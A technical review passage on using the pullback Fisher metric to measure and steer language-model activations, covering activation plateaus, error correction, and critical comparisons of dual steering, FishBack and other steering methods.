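Since δᵀGδ is never negative, its average is zero only if it is zero at every input. The null directions of Ḡ are therefore exactly those that are null at every input in the set. In the curved model, the null direction is (0, 0, 1) at the activation with h₃ = 0 and (0, −1, 1) at the one with h₃ = 1. The average of the two metrics has rank 3, so it has no null direction. Ḡ is therefore a cautious guide to which directions are safe to remove everywhere, but a direction that is null at a particular input may not be null under Ḡ.

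Averaging also hides effects confined to a few inputs. Suppose 99 inputs have λ = (6, 0) and one has λ = (ln 2, 0). The averaged squared length of a unit step along h₁ is 0.0074, which is 34 times too small at the one uncertain input. With equal numbers of each kind, the average is 0.127, which is 26 times too large at the confident inputs. In general, inputs with uncertain predictions dominate Ḡ because their H is larger. Dividing each G by its trace before averaging would give the inputs equal weight, but the result would no longer predict a KL divergence. Reporting the largest value of δᵀGδ over the set would preserve rare large effects, but it would not define angles, because the maximum of several quadratic forms is not usually a quadratic form.

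Picozzi tested an averaged metric on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The objectives were to prefer true statements and to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. For each objective, Picozzi averaged the gradient over four donor prompts, converted it into a displacement with a metric averaged over four reference prompts, and added it unchanged to the activations of eight unseen prompts. The objective rose on average in all 24 combinations of model, objective and step size. The smallest rise was 0.013 nats, at most about a quarter of the rise on the donor prompts.

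When the two had equal effects on the donor prompts, this displacement also changed predictions on the reference prompts' continuations 2.9 to 6.3 times less than a Euclidean one did. But the metric was computed from those same reference prompts. The unseen prompts were used to test whether the intended effect transfers, so this experiment did not test whether the averaged metric also limits side effects on new text.

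Another comparison in the same experiment tests variation between inputs more directly. Picozzi built displacements with a metric averaged over the donor prompts, and these changed the reference continuations at least 2.1 times as much as displacements built with the metric averaged over the reference prompts. If G were the same at every prompt, the two metrics would have given the same displacements. Each average covered only four prompts, so the factor could easily differ for other sets.

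### How far the quadratic estimate reaches

The table covers moves along h₁ between λ = (6, 0) and λ = (ln 2, 0) in the three-token model, in both directions. Each entry is the measured KL divergence divided by the value predicted from G at the starting point.

| Size of step | From (6, 0) towards (ln 2, 0) | From (ln 2, 0) towards (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.87 |
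| 4 | 5.47 | 0.66 |
| 5.31 (the whole way) | 9.58 | 0.56 |

G underestimates the effect of a step from the confident prediction, because the output becomes more sensitive along the way, and overestimates the effect of a step from the uncertain one. The estimate is accurate to 10 percent for steps up to about 0.3 from the first point and 1.7 from the second, so a step size that is safe at one input may not be safe at another. Limiting the KL divergence instead of the step size doesn't solve this. A step of 2 from (6, 0) causes a divergence of only 0.02 nats, but G underestimates it by a factor of two.

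The first correction to the estimate shows where the error comes from. Move the activation a distance t along a straight line, and let a and b be the first and second derivatives of the logits with respect to t at the start. Then, as Picozzi derives,

KL = ½t² Var(a) + ⅙t³ [μ₃(a) + 3 Cov(a, b)] + …

where the variance, the third central moment μ₃ and the covariance are taken over tokens under the current probabilities. The μ₃ term comes from the change in H, and the covariance term from the change in J. In the curved model, for a step along h₂ and h₃ together, the covariance term makes up three quarters of the correction.

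Picozzi tested the local prediction in 11 models by measuring how quickly it deteriorates as steps get larger. The prediction was how much less a displacement based on G would change the rest of the output than a Euclidean displacement with the same effect on the objective. At three step sizes, the largest ten times the smallest, the measured advantage was 0.92, 0.86 and 0.76 of the predicted advantage. This ratio fell with each increase in step size in all 11 models. For moderate steps, the μ₃ term helped predict which cases would deteriorate most, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.75. For larger steps the correlation changed sign, so the μ₃ correction is also useful only over a limited range.

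Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distance within which the estimate holds. If the error is at most C‖δ‖³ and the smallest eigenvalue of G on the subspace in use is m, then the error is at most a fraction η of the quadratic term whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ηm/(2C). This radius is tiny when m is tiny. The bound is conservative because it combines the smallest quadratic term with the largest error, which usually occur in different directions.

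The displacement computed from G can stay useful well beyond this radius. Wang and colleagues tested this in a synthetic softmax model small enough that they could find the displacement with the smallest true KL divergence. In three versions of the model, their steps exceeded the radius by median factors of 82 to 1,183. The median cosine between the displacement from G and the true optimum was still at least 0.997, and the Euclidean displacement caused 1.6 to 2.4 times as much divergence. The steps probably exceeded the radius by so much largely because the bound is loose, since they changed the concept score by only 0.1. Trained language models can also respond to larger steps much more abruptly than this smooth synthetic model.

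### Activation plateaus and stable regions

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) perturbed activations at an early layer of GPT-2 Small and measured the effect on late layers and on the prediction. They expected real activations to resist small perturbations, with the output staying nearly constant up to some distance and then changing. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) describe the same pattern between two inputs. As one input's activation is moved towards the other's, the output changes little for most of the way but shifts suddenly somewhere in the middle. An activation plateau is the neighbourhood of an activation in which the output changes little.

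The KL divergence grows with the square of a small step, so its graph starts flat even in a model without plateaus. But the Euclidean distance between the original and altered final vectors grows in proportion to a small step, so a flat start in that graph is evidence that sensitivity increases further out.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used this Euclidean distance in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took two prompts, A and B, and replaced the activation at A's last token after the first layer with a mixture of the two prompts' activations, increasing B's share in 50 steps. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed nearly constant, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions changed similarly,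 so the jump also affected the prediction. Between prompts with similar meanings, the change in output was close to linear.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was nearly straight in untrained models, grew steeper during training, and was steeper in larger models. They conclude that training divides the activation space into stable regions with sharp boundaries.

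Normalisation alone could produce a mild version of this curve. On a straight line between two perpendicular activations of equal length, the direction turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends, and normalisation discards the length. But the untrained models have the same normalisation and show almost no jump, so most of the effect must come from training.

The regions do not simply match the linear pieces that activation functions divide the space into. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign during an interpolation that seemed to cross only one boundary. When Janiak and colleagues intervened after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. The later study of error correction described below found plateaus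 in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the Gemma version or the method.

Plateaus seem to surround the activations that a model actually produces. The artificial activations in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* had no plateaus around them, even though they did well in a test of sensitivity to direction. G should therefore be measured at real activations and then averaged, rather than measured once at the average activation. That point may not lie on a plateau, so the result there could be quite different.

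### What a metric measured on a plateau misses

Suppose the later layers of the three-token model compute λ₂ = 2h₂ + 3s(h₃), where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 1))) rises steeply from 0 to 1 around x = 1. The table compares the KL divergence that G predicts with the true value for steps starting at h = (ln 2, 0, 0).

| Step along h₃ | Predicted KL divergence | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
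| 0.5 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.25 |
| 2 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 |

G depends only on derivatives at the starting point, where the sigmoid is almost flat. It correctly assigns h₃ almost no effect there, but it contains no information about the boundary at h₃ = 1. Checking with small steps would not expose the boundary either, because a divergence of 10⁻⁹ nats is lost in rounding error and h₃ looks like a null direction.

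Inverting G makes the problem worse, because the inverse is dominated by directions with small eigenvalues, and these include directions where the output is flat nearby but changes with a larger step. If a probe reads h₂ and h₃ with equal weight, and damping is 1 percent of the largest eigenvalue, the displacement is about 60 times as large along h₃ as along h₂. G assigns almost no distance to the movement along h₃, but that movement takes the activation across the boundary long before the step along h₂ is large enough to matter.

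### Evidence for feature-specific error correction

Plateaus might exist because networks correct errors. When a model stores more features than it has coordinates (superposition), each active feature produces weak false signals of others. If the model also computes with features stored this way, theory predicts that it has to suppress these weak signals without suppressing real features. It should therefore resist perturbations in general but respond more readily to those along single features.

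Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. They rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant. They then recorded the angle at which the second-to-last layer had moved by a set amount, half of the smaller of the two largest responses along the single directions. Each response was the median over 30 short texts. For pairs of directions they also tried mixtures, and fitted the boundary of the plateau with the curve

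(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1

where x and y are the components of the perturbation that reaches the boundary, and x₀ and y₀ are the values for each direction alone. An exponent p of 2 gives an ellipse. With a larger p the curve bulges outwards, so mixtures have to be larger than an ellipse would require.

| Directions | Mean p (95 percent interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting prompts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
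| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The contrasting prompts differed in one property, such as gender or language. The exponents for the directions between them stayed above 2 in five other models, and also when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the response by KL divergence. The exponent fell steadily to 2 as they rotated the directions towards random ones. In a small artificial network with known features, the true features had exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6. The real features of language models could therefore have higher exponents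 than the table shows.

For any metric, the activations at a given distance from the starting point form an ellipsoid, so no choice of G can reproduce an exponent above 2 along those axes. A quadratic form also cannot make every feature more sensitive than every mixture when there are more features than coordinates. If its eigenvalues are all equal, every direction has the same effect, and if they differ, some mixtures of sensitive features have larger effects than the least sensitive features.

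However, the departure from an ellipse within a single pair is small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5 percent larger than on an ellipse, so an ellipse fitted at the boundary would be a good approximation there. The larger problem is that G measures sensitivities at the centre of the plateau, which can be quite different from those at the edge.

A tilted ellipse could also produce a fitted exponent above 2. The fitted curve has no term for an interaction between the two directions, and the mixtures combine them only with positive weights. If the directions partly cancel, as h₁ and h₂ do in the three-token model, their mixture has to be larger to have the same effect, even when the response is exactly quadratic. A cosine of about −0.09 under the relevant quadratic form would shift an equal mixture as much as an exponent of 2.3 does. Reversing one direction in each pair would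 distinguish the two explanations, because a tilted ellipse would then give an exponent below 2, while error correction would still give one above 2. The controls stay near 2, so cancellation between random directions can't explain the result, but related concepts may cancel more systematically.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may reflect a general robustness unrelated to error correction. The model could also be returning perturbed activations to a curved surface on which real activations lie, without using fixed feature directions. G would have the same limitation under any of these explanations.

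### Measuring larger changes

To move an activation a long way, one can take short steps and recompute G after each. Picozzi did this for 216 prompts in 16 models, limiting the measured KL divergence of each step to 0.02 nats. The paths accumulated 11 to 127 times less divergence than Euclidean paths with the same effect on the objective, so the metric's advantage persisted over longer distances. However, dividing a path into twice as many steps roughly halves its accumulated divergence, so this quantity is not a distance, and comparing paths requires using the same rule to choose their steps.

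Updating H takes little extra computation because the model computes the new probabilities anyway, but updating J takes much more. Wang and colleagues kept the first J on their larger models. They report that recomputing it took about 30 times as long and gave less accurate results, because the noise in each new estimate outweighed the benefit. Keeping J may be a sensible compromise where it changes slowly, but a fixed J cannot be used to detect a plateau's boundary, because the boundary is a change in J. Measuring the actual divergence after each step, as Picozzi did, can at least show that a step has crossed a boundary.

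One can measure the distance between two known activations by integrating the local length along a path between them. In the three-token model, the straight path between λ = (6, 0) and λ = (ln 2, 0) has length 1.43 in either direction. Using G only at (6, 0) would give 0.37, and using it only at (ln 2, 0) would give 2.65. Adding up ten equal steps from (6, 0), with G evaluated at the start of each, gives 1.32.

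This works less well across a sharp boundary. In the sigmoid example, the path from h₃ = 0 to h₃ = 2 has length 1.36, but four evenly spaced evaluations of G give 1.92 and five give 1.09, depending on how close they fall to the jump. A more reliable method is to run the model at points along the path and add up the Fisher–Rao distances between successive predictions. This needs no derivatives, and it includes a jump in the prediction even if no point lies on the boundary. In this example it gives 1.36 with any number of points. In general, the sum can still be too small if the prediction changes and changes back between two points.

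When only the two endpoint activations matter, the simplest remedy is to compare the model's predictions at each directly. This works for a step of any size and takes one run of the model per activation. But it doesn't show which way to move, so a search that relies on it alone has to try candidate displacements one at a time.

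## Steering as a test of the metric

If the pullback Fisher metric G correctly measures the effect of an activation change, steering with G should find the change that shifts one concept while disturbing the rest of the prediction least. Researchers have tested this by steering models with and without G and comparing the side effects. Steering with G usually has smaller side effects, but most tests measure them with a KL divergence similar to the one the method minimises.

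### The step with the least disturbance

Let the covector q give the concept's score, qᵀh, and let ρ be the wanted change in that score. The best small step δ minimises the predicted KL divergence, ½δᵀGδ, subject to qᵀδ = ρ. At the minimum, Gδ must be a multiple of q, because otherwise some movement that keeps the score fixed would reduce the divergence. Scaling the solution to the wanted change gives

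δ* = ρ G†q / (qᵀG†q)

The pseudoinverse G† inverts G on the directions that affect the output and discards the null directions. The null directions must not change the concept's score. This holds if q = Jᵀβ for some probe β on the final representation and H has full rank. Replacing G with the identity gives the Euclidean step, which moves along q.

Wang and colleagues prove that if a step δ has the same effect on the score as the best step δ*, it changes the outputs by an extra ½(δ − δ*)ᵀG(δ − δ*), as measured by G. A direction can therefore differ greatly from the best one and change the outputs only slightly more, if the difference lies along eigenvectors of G with small eigenvalues.

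In the three-token model at p = (½, ¼, ¼), let the concept be the choice between the first token and the third, scored by their log-odds, λ₁ = h₁. Then q = (1, 0, 0) and G†q = (6, 2, 0), which points along (1, ⅓, 0). The step ρ(1, ⅓, 0) has a predicted divergence of ρ²/12, two thirds of the ρ²/8 for the Euclidean step ρ(1, 0, 0). The Euclidean step raises only the first token's logit, so it takes probability from both of the other tokens. Moving along h₂ as well keeps the second token's probability constant to first order, so the first token gains probability only from the third.

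The table compares larger steps that raise the first token's share of the pair from 0.67 to 0.9. Dual steering recomputes the direction continuously during each step. The off-target divergence here compares how probability divides between the pair as a whole and the second token.

| | Euclidean step | One step along G†q | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in h₁ and h₂ | (1.50, 0) | (1.50, 0.50) | (1.50, 0.60) |
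| Final probabilities | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.707, 0.214, 0.079 | 0.675, 0.250, 0.075 |
| Total KL divergence | 0.260 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| Off-target divergence | 0.109 | 0.004 | 0 |

### Dual steering at the last layer

Park and colleagues developed dual steering for the final representation, where J is the identity. They assume that a linear probe β gives the probability of the concept W as σ(βᵀλ + b), where σ is the logistic function and b is a constant. Steering to a chosen probability then means moving λ to a hyperplane βᵀλ = c. They prove that the point λ̂ on this hyperplane with the smallest KL divergence from the starting prediction satisfies

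γ̄(λ̂) = γ̄(λ₀) + tβ

for some number t, where λ₀ is the starting representation and γ̄ is the mean unembedding row under the prediction. Dual steering therefore adds the probe to γ̄ instead of to λ, which avoids mixing covectors with displacements.

The proof differentiates the exact formula for the KL divergence, whose gradient with respect to λ is γ̄(λ) − γ̄(λ₀). At the minimum, this gradient has no component within the hyperplane, so it is a multiple of β. This result holds for changes of any size. For a small change Δ, γ̄ changes by HΔ, so the step solves HΔ = εβ for a small ε, which is the G†q rule at the last layer.

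Linking the total divergence to side effects takes another assumption. Suppose that the concept is male⇒female and the likely next words include "father", "mother", "uncle", "aunt" and "friend". A prediction is factorisable if the model in effect chooses a pair or a neutral word first, and then chooses the gender with the same odds in every pair. If "mother" is three times as likely as "father", "aunt" must be three times as likely as "uncle". The divergence then splits into two parts:

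KL(P₀‖P) = m KL(P₀ᵂ‖Pᵂ) + KL(P₀ᶻ‖Pᶻ)

Here P₀ and P are the predictions before and after steering, and m is the total initial probability of the pairs. Pᵂ is the distribution over the two genders, and Pᶻ is the distribution over pairs and neutral words. The first part is the same everywhere on the hyperplane, so minimising the total also minimises the second part, the off-target divergence. For the Euclidean step in the table, the first part is 0.151 and the second is 0.109.

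Real predictions rarely give every pair the same odds. The theorem also requires the probe score to determine the concept's probability, but it does not. Park and colleagues compared steered representations with natural ones that had the same probe score, and the concept usually had a lower probability under dual steering.

Another difficulty arises when only a few tokens are likely. If "father" and "uncle" hold nearly all the probability, H contains little besides the difference between their two rows, and HΔ = εβ has no solution for male⇒female. Park and colleagues add damping of 0.005 to H. At λ = (10, 0) in the three-token model, every entry of H is below 0.0001, so this damping makes the step almost exactly Euclidean. In their experiments, the early steps spread probability over more tokens, which enlarged H, and the movement of γ̄ then aligned more closely with the probe.

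They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images and so produces a softmax over images. For a text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", they steered Gemma from plain verbs towards third-person forms. Partway through, Euclidean steering gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When they steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, Euclidean steering temporarily made a picture of both animals the most likely. Dual steering shifted probability directly from cats to dogs, including from a cat with a bicycle to a dog with a bicycle. On average, dual steering kept the total probability of the pairs steadier than Euclidean steering did, had a lower off-target divergence and changed the ranking of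 the other outcomes less.

Dual steering's advantage over Euclidean steering depends on how the concept direction was obtained. The main comparison uses the difference between the mean γ̄ of two groups of contexts, which is a covector. Park and colleagues also tried the difference between the groups' mean λ, which is the kind of displacement most steering methods add. With this direction, Euclidean steering kept the pairs' total probability roughly constant for several concepts and had low off-target divergence, although the rankings could still shift. They expect this when nearly all the probability starts on the pairs and the direction favours paired words over neutral ones. Some of dual steering's advantage in the main comparison therefore comes from the baseline adding a covector to an activation.

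### FishBack at intermediate layers

Most steering methods act on intermediate layers, where the covector is q = Jᵀβ and the metric is the full G. Wang and colleagues tested their method, FishBack, on three verb inflections: the third person, the "-ing" form and the past tense. With each method they compared, they steered every context until the inflected forms had 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the total probability of all the verb pairs. Comparing the methods at these matched levels prevents one from appearing less disruptive only because its effect is weaker.

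Among the baselines, CAA adds the difference between the mean activations of two classes, and ActAdd adds the difference between the activations of a single pair of prompts. ITI takes its direction from probes on attention heads, while ReFT and Representation Surgery fit an intervention to data. Each entry in the table is the median ratio of a method's off-target divergence to FishBack's, so a value above 1 means FishBack's was typically lower.

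| Compared with | GPT-2 Small, all four layers | Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best baseline in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

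The five baselines scale one fixed direction, while FishBack updates its direction for each context over 30 steps. Some of its advantage over them could come from this adaptation. The Euclidean ablation, which replaces G with the identity, also adapts at every step, so comparing FishBack with it isolates the metric's contribution better.

The last row compares FishBack with the best baseline in each case, which can only be identified after the fact. That baseline beat FishBack in about a third of cases. In the quadratic model no direction can beat G†q, so these losses must come from the large steps, the approximations or the difference between the score and the quantity being minimised.

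Wang and colleagues found that the solved direction can have such a small component along q that reaching the target would take impractically large steps. They therefore make a large approximation, keeping only the part of the solved direction perpendicular to q and mixing it with q in a fixed proportion, so that the applied direction always has a cosine of 0.3 with q on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models. The ablation uses q alone.

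This fixed mix can add too much perpendicular movement. If the solved direction makes an angle θ with q, it adds tan θ units of perpendicular movement for each unit along q, and the quadratic cost rises with the square of the difference from that amount. The ablation uses q alone and adds none, while a mix with cosine 0.5 adds 1.73 units. The mix has a lower quadratic cost than q alone only if tan θ exceeds 0.87, which means the solved direction's cosine with q is below 0.76. For a mix with cosine 0.3, the break-even cosine is 0.53. The table lists these values with the number of comparisons, across all the baselines and the ablation, in which FishBack was significantly better.

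| Model and layer | Median cosine of solved direction with q | Break-even cosine | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 10 of 16 |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 14 of 16 |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 16 of 18 |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 18 of 18 |
| Llama-3-8B, 8 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 15 of 17 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 10 of 18 |
| Llama-3-8B, 24 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1 of 18 |
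| Qwen3-8B, 6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 15 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, 18 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, 27 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2 of 18 |

FishBack lost its advantage at the deepest layer of each larger model, the only two layers where the cosine is clearly above the break-even point. Wang and colleagues argue instead that the advantage disappeared because G's eigenvalues are less unequal at those layers, which leaves less to gain from correcting the metric. This explanation fits Qwen3-8B, but in Llama-3-8B the ratio of the largest to the smallest measured eigenvalue hardly changed between layers 16 and 24, while the number of significant comparisons fell from 10 to 1.

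Overshooting probably isn't the whole explanation either. In Qwen3-8B, the advantage is still clear at layer 18, which is at the break-even point. Picozzi, who applied the damped solution without a fixed mix, also found that the advantage in Pythia-410M shrinks towards the output. Repeating FishBack's deepest-layer tests with the solved direction itself would separate the two effects.

The fixed mix also complicates a test of whether the Jacobian matters. Wang and colleagues used H in place of G at intermediate layers, which treats the activation as if it were a final representation. On GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, H produced 1.35 to 3.56 times as much off-target divergence as G, and on Llama-3-8B the difference was not significant. But on the larger models, the direction computed with H was typically within about 26 degrees of q, and the mix then turned it to 60 degrees from q. H might have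 done better if the mix had not exaggerated the correction.

### Predicting the size of the advantage

G also predicts how much less disturbance the corrected step should cause, though Picozzi found that this prediction becomes less accurate as steps grow. For a direction u, the predicted disturbance for a given change in the concept's score is proportional to uᵀGu/(qᵀu)². The expected advantage is the value of this expression for q divided by its value for the damped solution (G + αI)⁻¹q, which is 1.5 in the three-token example without damping. Across all 3,515 of Picozzi's comparisons, the median ratio of measured to predicted advantage was 0.967. This is stronger evidence for G than a lower divergence alone, because an inaccurate G could still reduce the divergence but would be unlikely to predict by how much.

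Picozzi also steered two small instruction-tuned Qwen models, using objectives that sum log-odds over whole answers instead of single tokens. At equal average effect, the Fisher method's off-target divergence was 8 to 74 times lower for resisting sycophancy, 30 to 190 times lower for true statements about capital cities, and 4 to 550 times lower for writing style.

These factors are far larger than FishBack's, but the baselines differ. Picozzi's Euclidean method adds a gradient, and the version of CAA in these experiments adds an average of gradients. Both are covectors, whereas standard CAA adds a difference between mean activations. The large factors therefore reflect how poorly adding a covector to an activation works more than they reflect an advantage over common practice.

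The same correction can be used to edit a fact. Picozzi tested this in GPT-2 on 30 records from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false replacement facts, computing one displacement per record and scaling it to raise the log-odds of the new answer by 5. On average (geometric mean), the Euclidean edits changed the probabilities of other tokens 10.6 times as much as the Fisher edits. Both kinds of edit used the same rule to select which prompts to edit, so any protection of unrelated prompts came from that rule, not the metric.

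### A score close to the objective

For small steps, the lower divergence follows from the derivation, as Wang and colleagues say. They present their experiments as a test of whether the advantage persists at practical step sizes, appears in the off-target part and has the expected size. The answers are useful, but they don't establish that KL divergence, which ignores what the tokens mean, is a good measure of disturbance.

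FishBack's score differs from the quantity FishBack minimises, but it leaves out much of the disturbance. It covers only the tokens outside the verb pairs and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. If steering moves probability from "runs" to "eats", or from verbs to other words in general, the score doesn't change. In the three-token example, the score would be zero for every step because only one token lies outside the pair.

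Wang and colleagues selected contexts in which the verb pairs held at least 70 percent of the probability, so the part they measured has a weight of at most 0.3 in the full off-target divergence. They argue that this part dominates when the pairs have little probability, but these contexts don't meet that condition. Reporting the rest of the divergence, as Park and colleagues do at the last layer, would make the comparison much more informative.

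These contexts are also rare. Finding each one took 115 to 332 sequences of web text, depending on the model and inflection. Both forms of every verb had to be single tokens, so the test covers one grammatical choice at one position. It doesn't show whether a steered model then writes a coherent sentence.

The comparisons also leave out every case where either method missed a target. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, ActAdd reached only 13 percent of its targets, presumably the easier ones, so leaving out the rest probably makes it look better than it is. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack missed 25 to 32 percent of its targets and the Euclidean ablation missed 64 to 77 percent, so the ratio of 2.45 against the ablation describes a minority of cases. Wang and colleagues report these rates separately, but a single score that counted a miss as a failure would be easier to interpret.

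Some of Picozzi's measurements are more independent, including the changes on continuations of reference prompts and, for writing style, on neutral prompts, but they are still KL divergences. In a related fine-tuning experiment, Picozzi also measured task transfer and retained capabilities, and reports that these results did not support a conclusion broader than lower divergence on held-out prompts.

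### Longer text and methods fitted to activations

Methods that learn the shape of natural activations are a useful comparison because they choose a direction without using the output distribution. One example is manifold steering, which moves activations along a fitted curve. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) fits a nonlinear map with a polynomial version of principal component analysis. It shifts the mapped activation along the difference between class means, maps it back, and restores the part of the original activation that the map lost. The path is straight in the mapped space but curved in activation space.

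The evaluation compared curved and linear steering on two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, by how far each method moved the model's behaviour. In multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking, the curved method had a larger effect than linear steering in seven of eight comparisons. In open-ended answers, where another language model rated traits such as humour and rudeness, the curved method was better in three of eight comparisons, worse in four and equal in one. Steering Llama towards rudeness raised the rating by 26 points with the curved method and by 86 with the linear one.

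Success on answer probabilities may therefore not carry over to written text, and the tests of dual steering and FishBack used only probabilities. However, the scores in *Curveball Steering* measure only the strength of the intended effect, so they can't show which method has smaller side effects.

Raval and colleagues motivate the method with the ratio of shortest-path length to straight-line distance in an autoencoder's latent space. This ratio depends on scale as well as curvature, so a linear decoder that triples every latent vector gives a ratio of 3 even though it adds no curvature. The ratio also measures the shape of the activation data without reference to the output. It is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that activations need curved steering, and it is mostly irrelevant to G.

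Wang and colleagues discuss both fitted methods but do not use them as baselines. A fairer test would have each method write full answers to the same prompts, and would match the strength of the concept by human ratings or an independent classifier instead of log-odds. It would then measure accuracy on unrelated questions, fluency, and whether the answer keeps its facts and topic. The comparison should include ordinary CAA because it takes little compute and came closest to FishBack on GPT-2 Small. If G†q still caused the least damage at equal strength, that would be evidence that KL divergence captures the side effects people want to avoid.
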